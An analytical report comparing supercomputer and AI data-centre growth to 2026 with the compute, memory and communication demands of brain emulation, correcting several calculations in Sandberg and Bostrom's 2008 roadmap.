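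Four years is a short period from which to infer a new trend, and growth has slowed before. Sunway TaihuLight reached 9.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s in June 2016, and in November 2019 the fastest machine, Summit at Oak Ridge, reached only 1.49 × 10^17, which implies a doubling time of five years. Japan's Fugaku then nearly tripled the record in a single list, with a score of 4.16 × 10^17 that Data Center Dynamics (2021) dates to June 2020. One very large machine could again raise the record sharply, but it would have to be ten times as fast as LineShine to return to the trendline.

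The list as a whole gives a steadier measure, because it does not depend on one machine. As early as November 2020, TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve". The 500 machines then had a combined speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By November 2026 the total had reached 1.957 × 10^19, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). It therefore doubled every two years, faster than the record's recent growth but much slower than the trendline. In the last six months of that period it grew only 4.4%. The speed needed to qualify for the list grew more slowly over the same six years, from 1.32 × 10^15 to 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s, doubling about every 5.4 years.

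### The growth rates in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom express growth as a decade time, the number of years in which speed increases tenfold. They give three, which they describe as rates for supercomputer price/performance, supercomputer power and commodity computers. Dividing by 3.32 turns a decade time into a doubling time:

3.7 / 3.32 = 1.1 years

3.9 / 3.32 = 1.2 years

6.4 / 3.32 = 1.9 years

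The 3.7 years came from a fit to the TOP500 data for 1993 to 2008. It agrees well with earlier work by the computer scientist Dror Feitelson, who found a doubling time of 13.5 months for 1993 to 2003. (The roadmap converts this to a decade time of 3.82 years, but 13.5 months times 3.32 is 3.74 years.) Although the TOP500 data contain no prices, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the fitted rate to speed per dollar, starting from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. This assumes that the price of a leading supercomputer stays the same while its speed rises. But they attribute part of the rise in speed to the growing number of processors in each machine, and more processors usually cost more.

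Summit provides a rough test of that assumption. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or roughly $130 million in 2007 dollars, the unit used in the roadmap. At its 2019 speed, a 2007 dollar bought about 1.1 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The roadmap's formula gives 9.6 × 10^9 for that year, more than eight times as much. From Roadrunner to Summit, speed per dollar doubled about every 1.6 years instead of every 1.1. Supercomputer prices are uncertain, but an error of a factor of two or three would not account for the difference.

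The roadmap's supercomputer dates also have the wrong starting point. They are supposed to be for a $1 million computer, but they start from Roadrunner's full speed in 2008, so they apply to a $100 million machine.

The 3.9-year figure, or 3.92 before rounding, describes absolute speed, which grew very regularly between 1993 and 2006. Sandberg and Bostrom apply it to the machine in 500th place, at a cost of around $10 million, because they thought a brain emulation project could easily get access to a computer of that size. Their formula starts from 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008, once its unit is corrected from FLOPS to millions of FLOPS. Counting from June 2008, it predicts about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for November 2026. The machine in 500th place has 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the prediction was nearly 160 times too high. The predicted speed is close to that of Fugaku, which is in ninth place.

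The slowest rate comes from John McCallum's data on the prices and speeds of off-the-shelf computers. The number of instructions per second that a dollar could buy rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown roughly as the 0.88th power of instruction speed, so a tenfold rise in floating-point speed per dollar would take 5.6 divided by 0.88, or 6.4 years. A direct fit to Linpack speed per dollar gave 7.7 years, with a range of 6.5 to 9.2, so 6.4 may have been a little optimistic.

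It has nevertheless held up best. The formula gives 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per 2007 dollar for 2025. At its launch price that January, Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card provided 1.4 × 10^9 at its peak 64-bit speed. The figure for a complete computer at its measured speed would be lower. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the card is about 60 times faster.

### Chips, power and money

Growth began to slow well before 2022. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* traces the change to 2008 and suggests that the end of Dennard scaling caused it. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers made transistors smaller and reduced the voltage in proportion, a given area of chip would use the same power as before. Each generation of chips could therefore have more and faster transistors without overheating. But very small transistors leak current, so by the mid-2000s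 engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, and clock speeds stopped rising.

Since then, designers have mainly added more processing units that work in parallel. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, each running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, a speed that desktop processors passed around 2001. Individual chips have kept improving, but more slowly than the TOP500 once did. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has risen by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Supercomputers can improve faster than their chips only if their owners buy more chips and supply more electricity.

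A supercomputer's electricity bill depends on its energy efficiency, which has almost stopped improving for 64-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that the most efficient TOP500 machine achieved 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt in 2013 and 6.5 × 10^10 in 2023, an improvement of 31% a year. In June 2026 the most efficient was KAIROS, a small system in Toulouse, with 7.3 × 10^10, an improvement of only about 4% a year since 2023.

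LineShine took first place because it is bigger, drawing 42.2 megawatts compared with 29.7 for El Capitan and 24.6 for Frontier. It is less efficient than both, performing 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt compared with 6.1 × 10^10 for El Capitan and 5.5 × 10^10 for Frontier, which is four years older than LineShine. At El Capitan's efficiency, a machine on the chart's trendline in November 2026 would need about 360 megawatts.

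Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that increasingly parallel machines might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space, but they still extrapolated from the past growth rate.

Still, 360 megawatts is not a physical limit. Colossus, a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train AI models, already needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, 35 times as much as Summit's. The TOP500 has mostly recorded government projects, and the slow growth of their budgets seems to have limited the fastest machine at least as much as the technology has. Governments could have had a much faster machine if they had paid for the chips and the power.

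### Fewer new machines on the list

On 16 November 2026, TOP500 (2026) announced that only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". The top ten had not changed since June. A year earlier, The Next Platform counted 45 new machines in *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). In 2018, more than a quarter of each list was new, according to ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2022 Our New Systems Analysis Top Shuffle but Little Change* (2022), so turnover has fallen by a factor of more than four.

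According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 blames a shortage of memory and other components, caused by the largest cloud companies buying so many, rather than a slowdown in technology. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

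This convincingly explains the record low, but it explains less about the top of the list. Growth in the fastest machine's performance had already slowed before the shortage, and LineShine uses Chinese processors with no AI accelerators. TOP500 describes the current list as a mature phase in the deployment cycle and says the next change at the top depends on when a new generation of large machines is ready. If that is right, some of the lost growth may come back.

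Some large machines are missing from the list because their owners do not submit them. Before LineShine appeared, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) said that China was known to have several systems of about 10^18 FLOP/s but no longer took part. Those systems were still missing in 2026, when TOP500 reported no big system from China other than LineShine. According to The Next Platform, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois does not submit results either.

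The missing Chinese machines probably do not explain the slowdown. If they are about as fast as Frontier, they would have raised the record only slightly. Counting any that were running before June 2022 would make growth since then look slower, because the record would have started higher. Only a secret machine much faster than LineShine would change this conclusion.

The AI companies' machines could make a much bigger difference. Microsoft did submit one, Eagle, which has 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips and an HPL speed of 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 3.9 × 10^13 per chip. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, all of them H100s or the closely related H200. At Eagle's speed per chip, it would score:

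200,000 × 3.9 × 10^13 = 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

That is 3.5 times LineShine's score and almost exactly the trendline's value in March 2025, 8.0 × 10^18. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because a computer with fourteen times as many chips loses more time to communication. But it suggests that the world's fastest computers may have stayed fairly close to the old trend until 2025, and that the TOP500 no longer includes them.

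### Fewer bits, more speed

The companies that build AI machines rarely quote 64-bit speeds, because training an AI model does not need such precise numbers. The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 significant decimal digits, while a common 16-bit format holds about three. In that 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is roughly 1.001, so adding 0.0004 to 1 gives exactly 1. A program that added 0.0004 a thousand times would still have 1 instead of 1.4. Errors like this make low precision riskier for detailed brain models.

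The chip can work much faster at lower precision. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, which lets many 16-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 64-bit multiplier. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to move. Eagle's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic works out to 5.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s per H100. Colossus's total of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic is 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, about 17 times Eagle's figure.

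The difference is even greater in shorter formats. Lux, a new American government machine at Oak Ridge, can perform 3.17 × 10^17 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10^19 in 8-bit and 4 × 10^19 in 4-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Its 4-bit speed is 126 times its 64-bit speed, an increase that would take more than eight years on the chart's trendline.

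The HPL-MxP benchmark measures how much of this speed a machine can use when the answer still has to be accurate. It solves the same kind of equations as HPL, but does most of the work in low precision and then corrects the result. El Capitan leads with 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 9.2 times its HPL score. LineShine is faster than El Capitan on HPL, but it has no accelerators for low-precision work. Its HPL-MxP score is only 3.6 times its HPL score, which puts it fourth with 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

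### The growth of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They fitted a trend to the peak 16-bit speeds of the 57 that were among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The growth came about equally from using more chips in each machine and from faster chips, which each contributed a factor of about 1.6 a year. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and power needs doubled each year.

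Companies' AI supercomputers grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year, than those of governments and universities, which grew by a factor of 1.9. Both rates are well above that of the TOP500 record, which grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between Summit in 2019 and El Capitan in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the two calculations use different machines, but it suggests that some of the difference comes from measuring AI supercomputers in 16-bit arithmetic and the TOP500 in 64-bit, since chipmakers have improved 16-bit speed more.

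Pilz and colleagues compare their result with a published growth rate of 1.45 times a year for the largest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. That rate must be wrong, because it would multiply speed by only 48,000 over 29 years, whereas the record rose more than 18 million times in the 29 years from CM-5 to Frontier, or 1.78 times a year. AI supercomputers have still grown faster, but the gap is smaller than in that comparison. The paper's figure of 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s for Summit in 16-bit arithmetic should evidently be 3.5 × 10^18, since Pilz and colleagues also say that Colossus is more than 50 times as fast.

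Comparing Colossus directly with the TOP500 record would exaggerate its advantage. Its 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s is 91 times LineShine's HPL score, but the Colossus figure is a theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, while LineShine's is a measured speed in 64-bit. When Pilz and colleagues compare 16-bit peaks, El Capitan has 22% of the speed of Colossus, which makes Colossus less than five times as fast.

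Epoch AI measures AI sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. The largest site had 80,000 in August 2024 and 760,000 at the end of May 2026, with the record doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest in November 2026. ITPro gives a combined 2.12 million for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which fits Epoch AI's earlier projections of about 1.1 million and 1.0 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100, Colossus 2 has a peak of around 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Extending the trend from Colossus at 2.5 times a year gives 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the same month, so the growth that Pilz and colleagues measured has continued.

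Ranking the sites by electricity gives a different order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and Stargate Abilene with 824. Each of the three has about twenty times the power LineShine needs. Epoch AI estimated these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

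The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity. These rates imply that capacity per watt has improved by about 40% a year, while the highest efficiency on the TOP500 has hardly improved. Much of the progress in chips has gone into low-precision arithmetic, which HPL does not measure.

An AI data centre differs somewhat from a supercomputer, however. HPL requires a whole machine to work on one problem, while the owner of a data centre can divide it among many users and tasks. Nobody has published an HPL score for Colossus 2, and multiplying its H100-equivalents by Eagle's speed per chip would not give a reliable estimate, because many newer AI chips have relatively little 64-bit hardware. Colossus 2's capacity of 10^21 FLOP/s is an upper limit on what a brain model could use, and it applies only to models that can work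 with 16-bit numbers.

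## How fast supercomputers run brain models in practice

LineShine's HPL speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s is about twice the published estimate of what a spiking model of the human brain needs. In 2026 a team from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou ran such a model on 81% of the machine. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. Brain models spend most of their time moving data, so a machine's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast it will run them.

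### Waiting for memory

In an HPL run with ten million unknowns, each coefficient takes part in about 6.7 million operations. A synapse in a spiking model requires far less work. When a spike arrives, the program loads the synapse's strength, adds it to the receiving neuron's input, and does not use that synapse again until the next spike.

Processors calculate much faster than memory can supply them with numbers. LineShine consists of 22,680 separate computers, called nodes. Each node can perform 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second, but its fastest memory supplies only about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. A node could do about 120 operations in the time it takes to load one 64-bit number.

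The level 4 model in the 2008 roadmap has 10^15 connections, stores eight bytes for each and updates all of them every millisecond. Just reading the connections would require:

10^15 connections × 8 bytes × 10^3 steps per second = 8 × 10^18 bytes per second

LineShine's fastest memory supplies 1.8 × 10^17 bytes per second in total, so the model would run 44 times slower than real time even if the arithmetic took no time. This estimate is optimistic because the connections fill 8,000 terabytes and the fastest memory holds only about 1,450. From the HPL score alone, one would expect a slowdown of less than five times, even with the higher level 4 demand of 10^19 FLOP/s.

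A program that updates each synapse only when a spike arrives loads much less data, 8 × 10^15 bytes per second if each synapse receives one spike per second. Memory delivers data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes or more, and the processor keeps recently used blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. The synapses of one sending neuron can be stored together, but the neurons they reach are scattered across memory. The block the processor needs is therefore often not in the cache, and it has to load the whole block to change one number. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes this as an inherent bottleneck for simulations on conventional computers.

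If two processor cores update the same neuron at once, one update may be lost, so many programs make one core wait for the other. CerebroSim avoids this wait by dividing the work in advance so that only one core at a time writes to any location in memory.

### Waiting for other nodes

Many spikes must reach neurons on other nodes, and the messages that carry them are small. In the human-scale run on LineShine, messages averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of this size would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages going the same way. Spikes in the model, as in the brain, take time to reach their targets, 76 time steps on average, so the program can also send them before they are due, whenever the network is free.

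In the usual method, nodes exchange spikes at intervals equal to the shortest delay between neurons, and all of them must finish one exchange before they continue. If the shortest delay is one millisecond, a model running in real time needs a thousand exchanges per second, and in each one the other nodes must wait for the slowest. More bandwidth would not remove the need to wait. *OACM* (2026), which proposes a less rigid method, describes processors that often sit idle waiting, and many small, inefficient packets.

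Researchers disagree about which delay slows brain simulations the most. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, name communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Based on earlier measurements, a companion paper to *Routing brain traffic* (2021) instead identifies the step in which a node delivers incoming spikes to its own neurons. The main bottleneck probably depends on the machine and the model, but in either case faster arithmetic alone would help very little.

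### A benchmark closer to brain models

HPCG, the companion benchmark to HPL, also solves linear equations, but each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns. For each coefficient, a typical program loads eight bytes for the number and four to record which unknown it belongs to. It then does one multiplication and one addition. LineShine's memory therefore limits its speed to roughly:

(1.8 × 10^17 bytes per second / 12 bytes) × 2 operations = 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s

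Its measured score is 2.2 × 10^16, or 1% of its HPL score. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives both scores for the leading machines:

| Machine | HPL (FLOP/s) | HPCG (FLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 × 10^18 | 2.20 × 10^16 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1.809 × 10^18 | 1.74 × 10^16 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1.353 × 10^18 | 1.41 × 10^16 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 4.42 × 10^17 | 1.60 × 10^16 | 3.6% |

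By its HPL score, LineShine exceeds the chart's lines at 10^15, 10^16 and 10^18. By its HPCG score, it exceeds only the first two and is 45 times too slow for the spiking neural network at 10^18. The HPCG score is still about twice the roughly 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s that a level 4 model needs at one spike per second if it calculates synapses only when spikes arrive.

Progress since 2020 also looks much smaller on HPCG. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

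So far, HPCG scores have predicted the speed of brain models better than HPL scores have. CerebroSim ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on four-fifths of LineShine, close to the whole machine's HPCG score. A model of the mouse cortex ran on Fugaku at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a little under half of that machine's HPCG score. The HPL scores were 90 times the model's speed on LineShine and 60 times on Fugaku. This comparison includes only two runs, but they used very different models and machines.

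### Counting links instead of operations

Counting the brain's signals is easier than deciding how many arithmetic operations it performs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains with computers in TEPS, the number of network links followed per second. In the Graph 500 benchmark, which measures TEPS, a computer builds a large random network, picks a starting point and follows the links outward until it has reached everything it can.

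A brain can't run this test, so AI Impacts counts every spike at every synapse as one link followed:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

In November 2014 the fastest machine on the benchmark, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. That was slightly above the low end of the range for the brain, but 28 times below the high end.

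AI Impacts treats its TEPS figure for the brain as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing. The figure leaves out signals within neurons, so it is of little use for estimating the requirements of level 5 or anything finer. Using it also assumes that a computer handles the brain's network about as easily as the benchmark's. The benchmark networks have about 32 links per node, while AI Impacts gives a neuron 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing synapses. If most of those links are local, the brain's network might be easier to process. But the benchmark requires less coordination. It takes only a few rounds of following links to cross a random network, whereas a real-time brain model may need a thousand rounds of communication each second. A machine that matches the brain in TEPS could therefore still run a brain model slower than real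 time.

### A human-sized network on 27 processors

The roadmap's list of large simulations includes one from 2005 with as many neurons and synapses as the level 4 model. Izhikevich simulated 10^11 of his simple neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors, each running at 3 GHz, or 3 billion cycles per second. One second of brain activity took 50 days, which Sandberg and Bostrom give as 4.2 million times slower than life. Multiplying the cluster's speed by the slowdown gives the amount of processor time that one simulated second cost:

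27 × 3 × 10^9 cycles per second × 4.2 × 10^6 = 3.4 × 10^17 cycles

If each processor performed one operation per cycle, the model required 3.4 × 10^17 operations per simulated second. Processors of that period could perform at most two 64-bit or four 32-bit operations per cycle, which would raise the total to 6.8 × 10^17 or 1.4 × 10^18. These figures are close to the published level 4 demand of 10^18 FLOP/s and well below the 10^19 FLOP/s calculated from the inputs to that estimate.

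LineShine is 27 million times as fast as Izhikevich's cluster, if its HPL score is compared with one operation per cycle on the cluster. In principle, it could run his model about six times faster than real time, but in practice the speed would not increase in proportion. The cluster took 70 minutes to simulate each millisecond, so a one-second delay in sending messages hardly mattered. A machine running in real time has to finish the same work, including all the communication, within one millisecond.

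Izhikevich also avoided most of the memory problem by having his program regenerate the model's random connections whenever it needed them, instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for this reason. An emulation has to use the connections of a particular brain, and no short formula is likely to generate those.

### The cost of a synapse

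Because synapses account for most of the computation, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest comparing simulations by computation per synapse. They miscalculate this for a 2006 simulation by Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues, which had 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses. They divide the computer's nominal speed, 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s, by the number of synapses and get 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse. But the simulation ran 5,942 times slower than real time, so each simulated second took 6.2 million operations per synapse. They make the same mistake with a simulation of part of the cerebellum that ran 4,500 times slower than real time. It took about 1.4 billion operations per neuron per simulated second, not 0.3 million.

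The same calculation works for other runs with a known slowdown. In 2007 James Frye and colleagues simulated 8 million simple spiking neurons, with synapses that could learn, ten times slower than real time. They reached this speed partly by combining all the spikes going from one node to another into a single message, much as CerebroSim does. In the same year Christopher Johansson and Anders Lansner simulated a network whose units were minicolumns, small groups of cortical neurons, rather than single neurons.

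NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of simple neurons, has run much larger models. In 2013 researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany used it on the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion randomly arranged synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes.

Golosio and colleagues developed a version of NEST for graphics processors. They tested it on a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 Nvidia V100 processors, which each have a peak 64-bit speed of about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the model ran 15 times slower than real time.

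| Model | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than life | Operations per synapse per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicolumns (2007) | 2.0 × 10^11 | 512 Xeon processors | 11 | 190 |
| Izhikevich's network (2005) | 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.2 million | 340 to 1,400 |
| Simple neurons that learn (2007) | 5.0 × 10^10 | 4,096 Blue Gene/L processors | 10 | 2,200 |
| Macaque visual areas (2025) | 2.4 × 10^10 | 32 V100 processors | 15 | 140,000 |
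| Random network (2013) | 1.04 × 10^13 | K computer | 2,400 | 2.4 million |
| Six-compartment neurons (2006) | 1.1 × 10^10 | Blue Gene | 5,942 | 6.2 million |

The last column includes calculations the machine could have done while it was waiting. It is based on the HPL score for the K computer and nominal or peak speeds for the others, so small differences are not meaningful.

Three of the runs agree fairly well with the roadmap's inputs. Level 3 allows 100 operations per connection per second, and the minicolumn model used 190. Level 4 allows 10,000 according to the roadmap's inputs, or 1,000 according to its published demand, and the network that learns used 2,200. Level 5 allows 1 million to 10 million per compartment, with about one compartment per synapse. Djurfeldt's model used 6.2 million per synapse, although it had far fewer compartments than level 5 requires.

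The two NEST runs used simple neurons but took many more operations per synapse than the level 4 inputs imply, 14 times as many for the macaque model and 240 times as many for the network on the K computer. This may be partly because arithmetic has improved faster than memory and networks. Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, whom AI Impacts quotes, describes a "tremendous imbalance" between computers' ability to calculate and their ability to move data. This imbalance leaves more of a machine's nominal speed unused. If 10^14 synapses each took as many operations as those in the macaque model, running them in real time would require a machine with a peak of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about five times LineShine's.

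Slow simulation also limits what researchers can study, because learning takes hours or days. Simulating a day of activity would take 15 days at the macaque model's speed and more than six years at the speed of the K computer run.

### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

The model of the mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku in 2025 is one of the largest brain models with detailed neurons. It has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. The Allen Institute in the United States supplied the biological data and the framework for the model, and several Japanese institutions worked on the simulation. The researchers hope to use it to study how seizures spread and how diseases damage neural networks.

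Feng and colleagues report that the model had 9 million neurons and that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, about 92% of the machine. At 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the computer performed 800 million operations per second for every neuron. Unless the model ran faster than real time, each neuron took at least that many operations per simulated second, at least 200 times the 0.3 to 4 million that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron. Their estimate assumes one to five compartments per neuron, so a more detailed model should need more computation. But the gap is large enough to suggest that their figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole mouse brain is far too low for a model of this kind.

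The mouse simulation is much closer to level 5 than the models of simple neurons are, but it covers only the cortex, not the cerebellum or the other structures that the cortex works with.

### Networks as large as a human brain

At least two programs have since simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. The first, the Digital Brain from Fudan University in Shanghai, ran on 14,012 graphics processors. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with 10,000 in the roadmap's level 4. According to Golosio and colleagues, it also does not store information about individual synapses, where a brain is thought to keep most of its long-term memories.

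Their own program does store each synapse, but they have not run it at this scale. Their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, whose rules did not allow a larger run. To estimate what a bigger machine could do, they had four processors each build a share of a much larger network, as if thousands of others were building the rest. This tests whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to set up, but not how fast it would run, because no neurons fire during the test.

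On this basis, they expect that JUPITER, a German supercomputer with an HPL speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, the same order of magnitude as the human cortex. This is an extrapolation to a network 39 times larger than the largest one they ran, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the team has "demonstrated" it. Golosio and colleagues also say that 3.5 × 10^13 connections would be about 10% of those in the human cortex, so by that count the network on JUPITER would have less than a third of the cortex's connections.

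CerebroSim ran a larger model, with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. Feng and colleagues report a weak-scaling efficiency of 91%, so the run took only about 10% longer when they enlarged the model and the machine together. This is compatible with using 1.1% of the peak, because scaling efficiency compares a program with itself on fewer nodes. The program already used only a small fraction of each processor's speed at smaller scales, and that fraction fell only slightly as it grew.

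At 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, CerebroSim performs 244 operations per synapse per second of computing time. If each synapse needed 10,000 operations per simulated second, as in the level 4 inputs, the model would run 41 times slower than real time. It would run faster if the program updated synapses only when spikes reached them, so the sustained speed alone doesn't show how close the model comes to real time.

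The team based the model's large-scale connections on magnetic resonance imaging, which shows bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. To save memory, CerebroSim can generate synapses as needed, as Izhikevich's program did. An emulation of a particular person's brain would have to store that person's measured synapses. At nine bytes each, 10^14 synapses would fill 900 terabytes, and the fastest memory on the nodes CerebroSim used holds about 1,180 terabytes. LineShine therefore has enough memory to store a person's connections in a spiking model of that size, but nobody has measured them. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the bandwidth between nodes the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

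## When the trend reaches each estimate, and how far the dates move

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a level 5 model, which includes the currents inside every neuron, needs 10^22 FLOP/s. On the chart's trendline, supercomputers reach that speed in 2037. If the record speed keeps growing as slowly as it has since 2022, they reach it in 2075. The choice of benchmark and the size of the budget can also move the date by decades.

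### The trendline's dates and the actual ones

The trendline starts at 8.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s in 1993 and doubles every 1.2 years. Putting these values into the crossing-date formula gives a date for each of the chart's ten lines:

| Estimate (FLOP/s) | Label on the chart | Trendline | First machine to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Analog network population model | 2009 | Roadrunner, June 2008 |
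| 10^16 | Functional simulation | 2013 | K computer, November 2011 |
| 10^18 | Spiking neural network | 2021 | Frontier, June 2022 |
| 10^19 | Neural simulation | 2025 | None by November 2026 |
| 10^22 | Electrophysiology | 2037 | |
| 10^25 | Metabolome | 2049 | |
| 10^26 | Proteome | 2053 | |
| 10^27 | States of protein complexes | 2057 | |
| 10^30 | Distribution of complexes | 2069 | |
| 10^43 | Stochastic behavior of single molecules | 2121 | |

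Roadrunner reached 10^15 fourteen months before the trendline did, and the K computer reached 10^16 twenty-one months before it. Frontier reached 10^18 ten months after the trendline. The trendline passed 10^19 in about August 2025, but LineShine, which leads the November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026), would have to be 4.5 times as fast to reach the trendline.

Tga.D fitted the trendline to records up to June 2022, which include all three machines, so the three dates that came out roughly right are not successful predictions. The first test is the crossing at 10^19, which the record is at least 15 months late in reaching.

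The gaps between the actual dates also show the slowdown. Supercomputers took 3.4 years to go from 10^15 to 10^16. The next two powers of ten took 10.6 years, an average of 5.3 years each.

### The roadmap's "earliest year" columns

Sandberg and Bostrom published their own dates beside the demands. One column gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough memory for each level. Two more give the earliest year in which it would buy enough processing speed, one based on supercomputers and the other on commodity computers. All three assume that Moore's law continues unchanged.

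The table below shows these dates. The fourth column is this report's recalculation of the supercomputer dates, using the roadmap's price formula.

| Level | Memory | Speed, supercomputers | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million | Speed, commodity computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Already in 2008 | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 |
| 4 | 2019 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| 5 | 2019 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
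| 6 | 2029 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |
| 7 | 2034 | 2048 | 2056 | 2093 |
| 8 | 2038 | 2052 | 2059 | 2100 |
| 9 | 2043 | 2063 | 2070 | 2119 |
| 10 | 2069 | 2111 | 2118 | 2201 |

The published supercomputer dates are too early for a $1 million machine. With its units converted to FLOP/s, the roadmap's formula is:

speed per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7)

In 2008, $1 million would therefore have bought 1.026 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Level 4 needs 10^18, which is 4.99 powers of ten more. At 3.7 years per power of ten, the trend reaches level 4 after 18.5 years, in 2026. The published date of 2019 comes from starting at 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of the whole of Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. A footnote to the level 3 date names Roadrunner as the machine that had reached the required speed. This starting speed is a hundred times too high, which makes every date in the column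 7.4 years too early.

The same mistake affects the roadmap's adjustment for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. The supercomputer dates already assume $100 million, so $1 billion is ten times as much and brings the dates forward by 3.7 years. Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to subtract 11.1 years, which is right for a thousandfold increase in budget. Subtracting 11.1 years from the level 4 date gives 2008, when 10^18 FLOP/s at Roadrunner's price would have cost about $97 billion.

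Even the corrected date for level 4 was too early. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of El Capitan at $600 million. At the same price per FLOP/s, 10^18 FLOP/s costs about $330 million, or roughly $215 million in the roadmap's 2007 dollars, which is more than 200 times the budget in the column heading.

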